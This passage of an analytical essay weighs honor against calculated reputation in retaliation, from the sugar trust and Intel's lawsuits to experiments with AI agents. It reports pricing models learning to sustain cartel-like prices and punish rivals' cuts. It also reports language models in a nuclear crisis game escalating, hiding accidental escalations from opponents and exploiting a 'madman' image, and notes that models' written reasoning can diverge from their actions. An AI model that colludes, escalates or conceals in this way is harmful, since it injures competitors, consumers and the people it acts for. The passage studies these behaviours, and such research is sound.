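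The low selling price suggests that the owners expected more price wars. That price made sense if they expected to earn about 4 cents per hundred pounds, when even tough competition should have left them 13. Genesove and Mullin attribute this expectation to the trust's reputation, since it had kept prices below the competitive level in 18 of the previous 22 months. The owners might instead have accepted a low price because they had run out of money, but Genesove and Mullin found no sign of pressure from creditors. They also admit that two wars are too few to show whether the reputation grew with each one.

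The best evidence that the trust fought for an audience comes from the end of the first war. By the middle of 1891, Havemeyer had secretly bought 45 percent of Spreckels's plant. Prices nevertheless fell again in October and stayed low until the trust had bought the three other independent refineries in Philadelphia, whose owners thought that Spreckels and the trust were still competing. Many of them learned of the secret deal only from court testimony in 1912. If Havemeyer's share was enough to keep the peace with Spreckels, the trust had no opponent left to be angry with, and it went on losing money to influence the onlookers. (Some of the effect may have had nothing to do with the trust's toughness, since anyone who expected Spreckels to keep competing would have sold cheaply.)

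Five small refineries opened between the price wars, and the trust left them alone until 1898. Havemeyer said of one established rival that "we could make our dividend without fighting him". In the chain store model, a single retreat ruins a firm's reputation for fighting, but the trust's reputation evidently survived these. The owner of a large refinery probably couldn't infer much from the trust's tolerance of small ones.

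The timing of the wars also looks calculated. The trust paused them in summer, when fruit canning raised the demand for sugar. It sold far more sugar than its new rivals, so low prices hurt it most in those months. In the second war, it paused when taking a dollar of profit from the newcomers meant losing more than about four dollars itself, and it resumed when the ratio fell to about four. A manager who only wanted to hurt his rivals might have fought hardest in summer, when low prices would have cost them the most.

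Pride may still have played some part. Spreckels came to Philadelphia partly to retaliate for the trust's move into California, where he dominated the sugar business. During the first war, a nervous director of the trust reached a tentative peace with him. Havemeyer stopped it by threatening to resign and build competing refineries, and years later he admitted the threat had been empty. Genesove and Mullin's figures show that the wars could be profitable, but not whether pride also motivated Havemeyer.

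### Lawsuits as a warning to others

A company can also build a reputation for toughness in court. *Reputations for Toughness in Patent Enforcement* (Agarwal, Ganco and Ziedonis, 2009) cites estimates that a patent costs about $20,000 to obtain, while a patent lawsuit of average complexity costs $3 million to $5 million. A suit can therefore cost more than it recovers and still be worthwhile if it discourages other companies from using the owner's inventions.

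In the 1980s, Intel's chief executive worried about engineers who left for start-ups and took the chipmaker's technology with them. He reportedly ordered his top lawyer to file two intellectual-property suits every quarter. Anger does not easily explain a quota for lawsuits, because the quota applies before anyone has done something to provoke one.

Agarwal and colleagues studied 270 patent suits that American semiconductor companies filed between 1973 and 2001, along with 1,166 moves by inventors between companies. When a company hires an inventor, its later patents tend to cite the inventor's former employer more often, which suggests that knowledge moved with the inventor. Their main estimates imply that hiring one inventor roughly doubled these citations if the former employer had filed no suits in the past five years, but raised them by only about 60 percent if it had filed five.

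The estimate barely changed when the researchers accounted separately for companies that the former employer had sued. So the suits seem to have also influenced companies that weren't sued, as a reputation should. The effect was about twice as strong when the hiring company was small, young or privately owned, probably because such companies find a lawsuit harder to survive. Citations are an imperfect measure, however, because a company that feared a suit might have used the technology without citing it.

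### Whom the shipping cartels spared

Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, examined how British shipping cartels treated new competitors between 1879 and 1929. The cartels were 40 percent less likely to try to drive out a newcomer whose owner had high social status. If companies fought only for profit, we might expect the owner's status to make no difference.

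Podolny and Scott Morton's further analysis supported the explanation that cartel members took high status as a sign that a newcomer would cooperate once inside the cartel. They also considered whether members were sparing fellow gentlemen, and whether high status meant family money and therefore a long and expensive fight. A dispassionate agent would also use status as a sign of cooperation if it was reliable. Feelings may have influenced whom the members trusted, but the 40 percent figure is not good evidence that they did.

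### Programs that learn by trial and error

Pricing programs in economic experiments usually use Q-learning. Such a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation, updates the table after every result, and tries random actions less often as it learns.

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pairs of pricing programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. If one cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and the price war lasted a while before prices recovered. Nobody had told the programs to punish, and they chose prices using a table of expected profits, so the punishment did not come from pride. Other economists have since argued that some of these results come from quirks of the learning process rather than strategy.

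Tran and Yu (2026) tested the programs again in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, using a method that measures punishment directly. When one program cut its price, the other, which has no honor motive, punished it by cutting its own price about 1.3 times as much in the next period. The program that cut first lost money overall.

The same kind of program did not learn to punish in a second simulated market, where traders with inside information buy and sell an asset. The less these traders buy and sell, the less they move the price against themselves, so they can all gain by holding back. The programs did hold back, almost as much as a cartel would. But when Tran and Yu made one of them trade more aggressively, the other did not react, and the first earned more by doing so. Both programs had stopped trying aggressive trading because random orders from other traders made it look unprofitable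 a few times early on, and this shared mistake let them earn more than competitors normally would.

### Forcing a price cut in a copied market

High prices alone don't show that a firm is ready to punish a rival, so Tran and Yu copy a running market and force one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single period. They then compare how that firm's rival behaves in the copy and in the original.

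Suppose both firms charge 1.81, and the test makes one of them charge 1.63 in a copy of the market. If the rival's next price is 1.63 in the copy and still 1.81 in the original, it has fully matched the cut. Both markets use the same random numbers, so any difference between them comes almost entirely from the forced cut.

Even with no wish to punish, a firm that considers only its current profit follows 29 to 44 percent of a rival's price cut, depending on the prices. Tran and Yu count high prices as enforced only if the rival responds by more than this and the cut ends up losing money for the firm that made it. They checked this test by telling some language models to punish cuts, and it detected the punishment.

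In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) let language models decide how much to produce. Together, the models produced too little and pushed the price as high as twice the competitive level (three times, according to the abstract). The researchers reason that the models were either bad at maximizing profit or understood that producing more would bring retaliation, and they mostly dismiss the first explanation because the models did well against simpler opponents. But they never forced a model to produce more to see whether the others would retaliate. Tran and Yu found pairs of agents that kept prices high and made good profits even though neither would have retaliated.

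### What language models learned from their rivals

Tran and Yu trained small language models to set prices by reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward. Most of the runs used Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters. The training credited each price with the profit from its own period and from later periods, so it could reward a price that gave up profit at first to earn more later.

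In their market, each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither firm gains by changing its price alone, is about 1.47, and the price that maximizes the two firms' joint profit is about 1.92. Before training, the model charged far more than either price and did not respond to its rival. The strategy it learned depended on the rival it trained against.

| Rival in training | What the model learned | What happened when two copies met | Would a 10 percent cut pay? |
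|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | To charge about 1.50 whatever the rival does | Prices stayed near the competitive level | No, because the price is already low |
| A rival that copies the model's last price | To keep its price high | Both charged about 2.00 and neither answered a cut | Yes, in all three runs |
| A rival that often undercuts | To copy the rival's last price | In seven of nine runs, prices stayed high and copies matched cuts | No in four of the seven, yes in the other three |

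A model trained against a rival that copied its prices one period later learned not to undercut, because the rival would match any price cut. It never learned to punish undercutting, because that rival never undercut first. When Tran and Yu paired the model with a copy of itself, both charged high prices, even though either could have profited by undercutting the other.

The third rival, which Tran and Yu call the cheater, cut the joint-profit price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods. The model learned to copy these cuts. Two instances of it then charged about 2.00 and earned nearly one and a half times the competitive profit. The pair that never punished earned almost the same, so prices and profits alone could not have distinguished the two pairs. Tran and Yu then forced a 10 percent price cut against each model. In the first run, the cut gained 39 percent of a period's competitive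 profit against the model that never punished and lost 18 percent against the model that copied.

So a model with no evident pride can enforce high prices, but the enforcement was weak. Two of the four successes were narrow. Price cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable even when the other copy matched them. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until they were selling at cost or below. The copies also followed price rises, so they were probably repeating the rival's last price rather than retaliating in any fuller sense. This looks like a fixed rule of the kind training can produce, though it affects a rival in much the same way as a deliberate threat.

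### The price war that the models never found

If the model answered a cut with a price at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the cheater's new price, the cheater stopped undercutting for ten periods. A price of 1.34 was always low enough. This response is a small version of the chain store's price war, in which the store loses money now to gain more later. Early in a session, it would have earned the model more than matching the cut, by about one period's competitive profit.

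None of the language models learned to answer the cheater with a price war. In each of the nine main runs, the model answered the cheater about 40,000 times and tried the price war between 5 and 23 times. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an action only after the model has tried it, and so few tries had almost no effect. Against rivals that cheated more often, a price war would have earned 9 to 19 percent more than any alternative, but the models still didn't learn to start one.

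Matching was much easier to discover. The model's instructions included a record of recent prices, so it could match a cut by repeating a number from the record. Matching was also profitable in the very next period, because the cheater went back to its high price whether or not the model had responded. The record did not include the price for a war. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34," most of the trained models opened with that price without provocation. This shows how readily the models copied numbers, but the added line did not teach them when a war was worthwhile.

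Q-learning programs did much better, even though both kinds of agent had the same incentive and the language models had already learned a great deal about price wars from their training text. The Q-learning programs did better because they try every price many times. They learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed about 30 times as much experience as the language models had. With the same amount, they learned it in only one run of 50.

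Tran and Yu then made the language model try the price war. In one of every ten answers to the cheater, they replaced the model's price with a war price and trained the model as if it had chosen that price itself. The model then learned the price war in all four runs and used it in 30 to 58 percent of the answers it chose itself. It did not learn the price war when they left the forced prices out of the training update, or when they forced a low price at times the rival had not cheated. Forcing random prices worked in two of three runs, but slowly.

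The model mostly used what it learned this way only in the situations where it had learned it. Copies that met each other settled at about 2.00, a price the cheater never charged. In three of the four runs, they waged a price war only early in a session or after a cut from the price the cheater usually charged. They matched a cut from 2.00 just once, so undercutting them was profitable. In the fourth run, the copies also waged a price war after a cut from 2.00, and every cut that Tran and Yu tested against them lost money.

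This failure may not generalize far, because the models were small and trained briefly. A slightly milder price war also earned them nothing, so they got no signal that they were close. A rival that backed off gradually would have been easier to learn from. Size alone may not solve the problem, though, since untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters chose the price war in at most 1.5 percent of their answers.

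### Models that write about price wars

A language model could start a price war because it reasons, like a good player of the chain store game, that a loss now would deter the rival later. It wouldn't have to discover the tactic by accident. Tran and Yu also tested language models with no special training, which read the rules, kept notes and tried to maximize their total profit.

Of the nine pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished rivals for price cuts. When they forced a rival to cut its price by 10 percent, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, whereas a firm that considers only current profit would match 37 percent of it. GPT-5.2 stopped matching the full cut when told to consider only the current period, which suggests that it had been taking the rival's later behavior into account. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

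Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation in their notes, in up to 16 percent of their responses, but did not retaliate when a rival undercut them. GPT-5.2 wrote about them in 46 percent of its responses. The minutes about the *Mayaguez* present the opposite problem, since they show clearly what was done but not why. A model's talk of retaliation is poor evidence that it will retaliate, and an auditor who read only the notes would misjudge most of these models.

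Many of the high prices apparently came from models choosing plausible-looking numbers with little connection to the market, rather than from strategy. Tran and Yu gave the same instructions to six openly available models, running one both with and without reasoning, which produced seven sets of prices. They then multiplied every amount of money by ten. This did not change the real choices the firms faced, but six of the seven sets moved relative to the competitive and joint-profit prices.

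GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and Tran and Yu gave no newer model as much time to reason about prices. Later models may not be as poor at this. A price war is a simple idea, and a model that reasons carefully about a rival's next ten moves should be able to think of it.

### Having a reason to fight and acting on it

The chain store model assumes that the incumbent already knows its best strategy, but real agents have to find it. An agent with an incentive to fight will do so only if it happens to try fighting and notices that it benefits from it, works this out by reasoning, or copies someone who has learned it. People have trouble with this too. Nearly half of the Princeton students in the chain store experiment never tried to build a reputation, although it would have earned them money.

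Pride may therefore help people discover that retaliation benefits them, as well as making a fight feel worthwhile. A person who loses his temper retaliates without first working out whether it will benefit him, and if it does, he finds out. An agent without a temper has to learn this some other way. Agents without pride could therefore be less likely to fight than the chain store model predicts, at least when they learn by trial and error and rarely try anything costly.

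This protection is unreliable. Forcing the price war into one in ten of a program's answers was enough to teach the program to use it, and a developer could do something similar by accident, for example by training an agent on records of negotiations in which people retaliated. Fighting could also spread through competition, because only one of many slightly different agents has to find a profitable way to fight before others copy it.

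### Only two parties

In all of these pricing games, the same two firms meet in every period, so only the punished firm learns from the punishment. The experiments therefore show that agents without pride can punish a rival, but not that they would fight one rival to impress others, as the sugar trust did in Philadelphia and Intel did with its lawsuits.

Fighting one challenger to deter another would probably be harder to learn by trial and error. A pricing program that punishes a rival can detect within a few periods that the same rival has stopped undercutting. An incumbent that fights one challenger is rewarded when a different one stays away, possibly much later, and it never observes the challenge it prevented. If an agent trains against opponents with no information about its earlier disputes, fighting one can't deter the next, so there is no such reward to learn from. To test for reputation,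 an experimenter could add a third firm to Tran and Yu's audit, force the first rival to challenge the agent, and show the result to the third firm in one copy of the market but hide it in the other. If the agent knew which copy it was in, would never again meet any rival except the third firm, and fought harder when that firm could see the result, it would be fighting for reputation.

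## Language models playing national leaders in a crisis

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about honor, credibility and humiliation, so a model that refuses to back down may be calculating the value of a reputation, like the chain store, or imitating proud people. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and recorded their private reasoning as well as their moves. The models often wrote about reputation and never made a concession. But Payne had told the leaders to care about how they looked, so the tournament can't show whether the models had anything like pride or were responding to the situation he described.

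### Thirty options, from surrender to nuclear war

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each game, one player led State Alpha, which had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other led State Beta, which had a much larger army.

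Every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and, privately, an action that didn't have to match it. Neither model saw the other's choices until the turn was over. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Eight were concessions, the smallest of which was a symbolic gesture of restraint.

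No model chose any of the eight. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices. Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. Threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". They de-escalated even less often after tactical use (18 percent of the time according to the main text, 14 percent according to the appendix).

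Payne suggests that concessions were missing because training may teach models how to escalate but not how to capitulate, or because models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring suggests a simpler reason. Each turn, territory moved toward the side that had acted more aggressively, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession therefore lost territory immediately and gained nothing unless it happened to calm the opponent. At least one model, GPT-5.2, recognized the importance of territory, calling it "the only victory metric" in its notes.

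So a dispassionate agent that wanted to win would have had little reason to concede in this game, even with no reputation to protect. In the notation used earlier, the rules made *v* large for almost any escalation and kept *c* small. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a model that started a nuclear war lost nothing else.

### "Every rival worldwide"

On the fifth turn of a game between two copies of Claude, one copy considered backing down. It chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes instead, reasoning that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". This is the chain store's reasoning, but the game had only two players, so no other rival was watching, and no further dispute would follow.

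The other rivals came from Payne, who told the declining power in that scenario that appearing weak would "embolden other challengers worldwide". In another scenario, he told the players that three allies and four regional partners were watching, and that a leader who looked weak would cause a cascade of defections to the other side. Inside the story, *r* was large, and a dispassionate leader might well have fought. But in the game as Payne scored it, the onlookers could do nothing, so their opinion had no value. Claude could have produced the same sentence either by taking the story at face value and calculating accordingly, or by writing what a proud leader would say in such a story.

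The descriptions of the leaders make this even harder to determine. President Alpha worries about appearing weak, and credibility is the first of his main concerns. Premier Beta's main concerns are prestige, ideology and his personal legacy. The models repeated this language. Claude, playing a declining power against Gemini, wrote that looking unable to defend its borders would end its "personal legacy". Gemini, as Premier Beta, described its reputation in nearly the same words as the profile it had received. A model following these profiles would play a proud leader whether or not it had any pride itself.

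Payne expected the objection that he had primed the models with Cold War cues. He replies that a recognizable setting lets them draw on what they know, and that each model played both sides and kept the same style on each. He adds that the models behaved differently from one another, whereas they should have behaved alike if those cues had driven the results.

This is a good answer to the claim that the prompts determined everything. But both leaders had reason to care how they looked, and switching sides only exchanged a concern for credibility for a concern for prestige. Because a reason to care about reputation was present in every game, it could explain what the models had in common, including the talk of resolve and perhaps the refusal to concede, though it can't explain why they differed.

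A smaller experiment shows how much a prompt can affect a model's aggression. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day wargame in which one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. They scored each action from −2 for peace moves to 60 for a nuclear attack. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the average score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. The request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Since so short an addition had this effect, a page about credibility and legacy could plausibly make a model more aggressive.

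Elbaum and Panter also cut the score by 48 percent just by lowering the setting that controls how random the model's output is. Neither pride nor strategy explains that drop. The scoring scale is a likely reason, because a random choice can add 60 points but subtract only 2, so some of what looks like aggression in such games may be randomness.

### The same crisis with different players

In Payne's tournament, how far the crisis escalated depended on which models were playing. In the scenario with the watching allies, Claude and Gemini were staging nuclear demonstrations by the fifth turn, and at least one of them had threatened to destroy cities by the time the game ended after 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for the full 40 turns and never went beyond saying that they might use nuclear weapons, although one side was slowly losing territory. When GPT-5.2 played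 Claude, the result fell in between.

This comparison holds the structure fixed and changes the disposition, as the study of Southern presidents tried to do. It is cleaner in one way, because the rules and the story were identical. But each pair of models played only six games, spread over several scenarios. Payne says 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to establish all of his findings with statistical confidence. Newer models have since replaced all three models that played.

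The comparison also doesn't show that the models differed in pride. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which human raters reward helpful and harmless answers, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. That would be a disposition against fighting, and it hurt the model in games without a deadline, where it lost all four of its games against other models. Its opponents believed its statements about what it would do, but it usually said it would hold back. Like the Princeton students who always took the 160 points, it never built the reputation that the game rewarded, although it wrote in its notes that opponents might read restraint as weakness.

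GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak rose from 175 on Payne's scale (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900, which is above a threat to destroy cities. It won six of the eight games with a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and ordered a limited nuclear strike, which won the game.

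That strike can't have been a fight for reputation, because nobody was left to impress. The winner would get all the deposits, so the stake alone was worth fighting for. However, Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, and in one he told the players that the alternative was national annihilation and that "all options must be considered".

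Accidents provide some of the best evidence of calculation. Payne's program sometimes replaced a player's nuclear-level action with a more aggressive one and told only that player. This happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that the escalation was unintended, even though the prompts included a suggestion to consider doing so. After one accident, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to use that "madman" impression to secure its gains. It was apparently playing President Alpha, whose profile describes a cautious man. A leader who treats reputation as a tool can use it even when it comes from a mistake, which would give no particular satisfaction to a leader who valued firmness for its own sake.

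### Honor and strategy in the same texts

Payne thinks the models' strategic skill comes from human writing, partly from books on strategy and partly from inclinations in ordinary language. Gemini even named Schelling's "rationality of irrationality". But the same writing carries the honor motive. A model can learn from Kissinger's warnings about the *Mayaguez* that giving way invites further challenges, but also how a leader talks when he can't bear to look weak. There is no obvious reason that training on thousands of such passages would teach it to separate the two.

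The model's private reasoning therefore can't settle the question, just as the minutes couldn't for Ford's advisers. It may not even predict what the model does, since some of the pricing agents wrote about price wars and never started one. Payne had the models write their assessments before choosing an action, and what they wrote often matched what they did. This suggests that the writing had some influence on their choices, but that could be true whether they wrote about honor or deterrence.

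Some programs rely less on the language model. Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, combined a language model with a separate method of strategic reasoning to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. In a program built this way, the moves need not reflect any anger or pride in the messages. In Payne's tournament, by contrast, the same language model wrote the speeches and decided whether to launch the missiles.

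### What changes when the future gets shorter

Structure is easier to study in games with simpler rules and less of a story, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, cooperating can mean accepting less now in return for more later, as fighting for reputation can.

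Suppose another round follows with probability δ, and the other player cooperates until someone defects, then always defects. A player that always cooperates has an expected total of 3/(1 − δ) points. A player that defects from the start gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is better if δ is above 1/2.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this chance and told the models what it was. In their tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each round had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of being the last, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Two language models played against each other and ten standard strategies.

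| Chance that a round is the last | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 85 percent | 88 percent |
| 25 percent | 77 percent | 87 percent |
| 75 percent | 2 percent | 96 percent |

Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 77 to 2 percent when the expected future became shorter than the threshold, as a calculating agent's should. OpenAI's model became slightly more cooperative when the expected future was very short, and it was soon eliminated under the tournament's rules, which replaced low-scoring strategies with copies of high-scoring ones. The comparison is imperfect because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once and the mix of opponents changed during the tournament. Both models are also old now. Still, Gemini's drop is so large that it is hard to attribute to anything but the shorter future.

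Newer models show the same contrast. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 kinds of game, with the choices given abstract labels such as "Option J". In cooperation games that the players knew would last ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time at the start and more than half the time through the ninth round, but never in the tenth. Affonso compares this to models of reputation building in which a player maintains a good reputation while it is useful and then exploits it. The normal incumbent follows the same pattern when it fights early challengers and gives way to the last one.

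Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the final round, when cooperation could no longer affect later rounds. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, although it may also not have worked backward from the end of the game. If the first explanation is right, a language model can have a motive that, like honor, persists after it stops being useful. Here the motive makes the model gentler, but other motives that persist in this way might not.

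Such dispositions can change quickly from one version to the next, so a finding about one model's stubbornness may not hold for its successor. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 50 percent of its choices, while the later GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5 percent. Over a similar period, the cooperation rate of Google's small models rose from 8 to 57 percent.

### Attacks that have nothing to do with reputation

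Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, directly tested several features of strategic structure. Each agent in his game chooses every period whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing, second best if neither attacks, third best if both attack, and worst if it is attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin used GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model, and ran 80 games in each of four versions.

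| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65 percent |
| Three agents | 81 percent |
| Two agents that know there are ten periods | 100 percent |
| Two agents that can exchange public messages | 42.5 percent |

The Sonnet model's results show the influence of the game's rules most clearly. It never attacked in the basic version. With three agents, 30 percent of its games ended in an attack, and when it was told the number of periods, all of them did. The model was the same throughout, and Chupilkin's instructions didn't mention prestige or credibility, so the rules must have made the difference.

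The agents were not fighting for reputation, because the first attack ends the game and nobody can use it to impress a later opponent. The third agent is another possible attacker rather than a witness. GPT-5's reasoning was mostly defensive, since attacking guaranteed that it would avoid the worst outcome. Hobbes would have classed this as fighting from diffidence, meaning fear of others, rather than for glory.

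A known ending also had opposite effects in the two games. In the chain store game, backward induction from the last town rules out fighting. In Chupilkin's game, agents have no reason to hold back from attacking in a known last period and, by backward induction, no reason to hold back in earlier ones. Three-quarters of the wars in that version broke out in the first period. Whether a longer future makes agents more peaceful therefore depends on whether they would use it to reward restraint or to profit from a reputation for toughness.

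### Pride that an agent will pay for

The evidence so far concerns calculation. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) provides direct evidence of something like pride. Chen placed agents in small societies with two arbitrarily named groups, such as Blue and Gold, and had them share out points for ten rounds. Chen then presented the agents with invented events, asked how they felt about their group, and let them spend points to respond. The study tested 15 OpenAI models and repeated some tests on three Claude models.

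When a member of its group succeeded, GPT-6 Astra's reported pride rose from 1.0 to 3.0, apparently the top of the scale, and the share of its agents that gave up a point to display the group's badge rose from 0 to 79 percent. Reported pride rose in eight of the 15 models, and several others were already near the maximum. Shame was more widespread across models. When a member cheated, reported pride fell in all 15, and in 14 of them nearly every agent gave up a point to disown the cheater publicly.

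A model can report pride without giving anything up, so giving up points for a badge is closer to the behavior that matters here. Each decision was separate and the model had no memory of earlier ones, so it couldn't use a badge to influence later decisions. An agent that gives up points for a badge anyway acts as if it values the display for its own sake, whether or not it feels anything. It might also just be doing what people in its training text do when their team wins.

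Chen's other results suggest caution about reading group loyalty into this. In earlier studies of language models, agents that knew only a group's name strongly favored their own group, but they were dividing points between other players and couldn't keep any. When Chen let agents keep points, the median effect of the label alone fell from about 6 points out of 10 to about 2 in the models that had shown it. Apparently much of the group feeling was a performance that the models dropped once it meant giving up points. Payne's leaders were in a position much like that of the agents that couldn't keep points, since they could defend their honor with nuclear weapons and lose only a game.

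GPT-6 Astra was unusual in showing no label effect even when favoritism carried no penalty. In live play, it divided the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But it favored its own group by 5.6 points when Chen showed it an invented history in which each group had favored its own members, and it favored the other group when the history showed members doing that. Chen concludes that these agents conform to the behavior they have seen rather than having a fixed loyalty to their own side.

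This matters for resolve because conformity could lead agents to follow an honor code even if they don't care about honor. An agent that has watched its side refuse every compromise might refuse the next one for that reason alone. Chen didn't test this, but something similar seems to have happened in the South, where people kept following the code partly because everyone around them did.

The agents also held something like a grudge. Chen had two named members of an agent's own group target it for five rounds. On 14 of the 15 models, the agent then gave those two almost nothing when it divided points. On the stronger models, neither an apology nor the return of the stolen points changed this. But this wasn't fighting at a loss, because the agent lost nothing by withholding points, whereas an insulted Southerner who walked toward a 250-pound man risked being hurt.

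Pride in a teammate's victory is different from hating to back down. Chen's results make it plausible that some language models would make sacrifices for something like honor, but they don't measure how much a model would sacrifice to avoid backing down.

### A test with nothing but points at stake

None of these studies varies the number of remaining challengers and who can see the agent's actions while keeping everything else the same. A better experiment would give a language model the incumbent's role in a version of Tingley and Walter's game, with no countries, leaders or talk of weakness. The instructions would label the two responses to a challenge with arbitrary letters and tell the model to earn as many points as possible. The audience would be actual later players, unlike the fictional audience described to Payne's players.

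Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the Princeton experiment. To keep the calculation simple, the model decides only how to respond to the first challenger, and the program gives way to any later ones. The later challengers are also programs, and the model is told that each one is 20 percentage points less likely to enter if it has seen a fight.

Fighting then loses the incumbent 90 points at once but gains it an average of 28 from each later challenger that sees the fight. The 28 is 20 percent of the 140 points that keeping a challenger out is worth. The total gain is 84 points with three later challengers, which is less than the 90 lost, and 112 with four. A calculating incumbent should therefore give way when three are left and fight when four are left, while a proud one has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

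The experimenter would also vary who learns about the fight. Some games should have spectators who will never challenge the incumbent, to account for the shame of backing down in public.

| Who sees the response, with four challengers still to come | Calculating incumbent | Incumbent with a strong honor motive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Gives way | Fights |
| Only spectators who will never play | Gives way | Fights, perhaps more often |
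| The four later challengers | Fights | Fights, about as often as before spectators |

The chain store game is famous, so a model might fight early challengers only because incumbents do so in its training data. Changing the numbers would show whether it is repeating that pattern. If a fight made each later challenger only 5 percentage points less likely to enter, the incumbent would gain 7 points per later challenger and should give way unless at least 13 were still to come. The experimenter should also repeat each game many times and in several wordings, since Chen found that rewriting one prompt in plain prose removed an effect of almost 4 points on a smaller model.

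After getting a baseline from the neutral version, the experimenter could add Payne's leader profiles to the same game without changing the payoffs. Any extra fighting would come from the profiles. If a model fought in the neutral version even with no challengers left and nobody watching, neither the payoffs nor the story could explain it. Assuming the model had understood the rules, the likely cause would be something like an honor motive or a fixed habit of retaliating.

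## AI agents that can be inspected, copied or renamed

The chain store can bluff because its challengers see only what it does, and it can build a reputation because it trades under the same name in every town. AI agents may differ on both points. A counterpart might be able to read an agent's code or test a copy of it in private, and an operator can give an agent a new name, new instructions or a different underlying model overnight. These differences could remove much of the incentive to fight for reputation, though some could strengthen it.

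### Evidence that arrives without a fight

Dilmé and Kolb modify the chain store game so that all challengers see a signal at the end of each period about whether the incumbent is tough or normal, regardless of what the incumbent has just done. They write about firms, so applying their model to AI is an extrapolation. But a published safety test, a leaked set of instructions or a study of a model's internal workings could give an AI agent's challengers the same kind of evidence.

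The signal can be quite weak. In the numerical example, it averages 1 for a tough incumbent and 0 for a normal one, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Someone who had no idea of the type and guessed from one reading would be right only about 63 percent of the time. But the readings accumulate, so a normal incumbent's reputation tends to fall even when nobody challenges it. A fight raises its reputation again, and challengers then stay out for some periods, until the signals have weakened their belief that the incumbent is tough enough for one of them to enter.

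A normal incumbent therefore has to ask how many quiet periods a fight will buy. Each is worth *v*, and the fight costs *x*. If the incumbent is very patient and starts with a low reputation, the average number is

*N* = (ln(1/*q*) + *o*)/*D* − 1.

*q* is again the probability of a fight at which a challenger breaks even by entering, and ln(1/*q*) is the margin of safety that a fight creates. *D* measures how much one signal reveals, on average, about a normal incumbent. The last term, *o*, corrects for the fact that the signal that finally brings in a challenger usually lowers the belief by more than necessary. In a long series, a very patient incumbent can deter every early challenger only if *x* is at most *Nv*.

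In the example, *q* is 1/2 and *D* is 2/9, so a fight brings fewer than five quiet periods on average but costs as much as five are worth. The incumbent therefore can't keep everyone out, however patient it is. Without signals, a patient incumbent could, because one fight could bring peace for most of the series. The result depends on the payoffs, though. In Selten's version, a price war costs only two-thirds of what a quiet town is worth, so a patient incumbent could still deter everyone with the same signal present.

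As signals come close to fully revealing the incumbent's type, the outcome approaches Selten's, in which a normal incumbent gives way to everyone who enters. If signals reveal little enough, Kreps and Wilson's result holds, and the incumbent deters everyone early in a long series. Between these extremes, an incumbent that challengers already think is probably tough can still deter them for a while. But if it is actually normal and the series is very long, challengers will enter in nearly every period.

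Signals can also cause fights. When deterrence is incomplete, challengers enter and a normal incumbent fights some of them to restore its reputation. Challengers gain from the signals on average, but Dilmé and Kolb show that the incumbent loses more than the challengers gain whenever *v* is greater than *k*. By the same reasoning, AI agents that others can partly read might fight more than agents that nobody can read.

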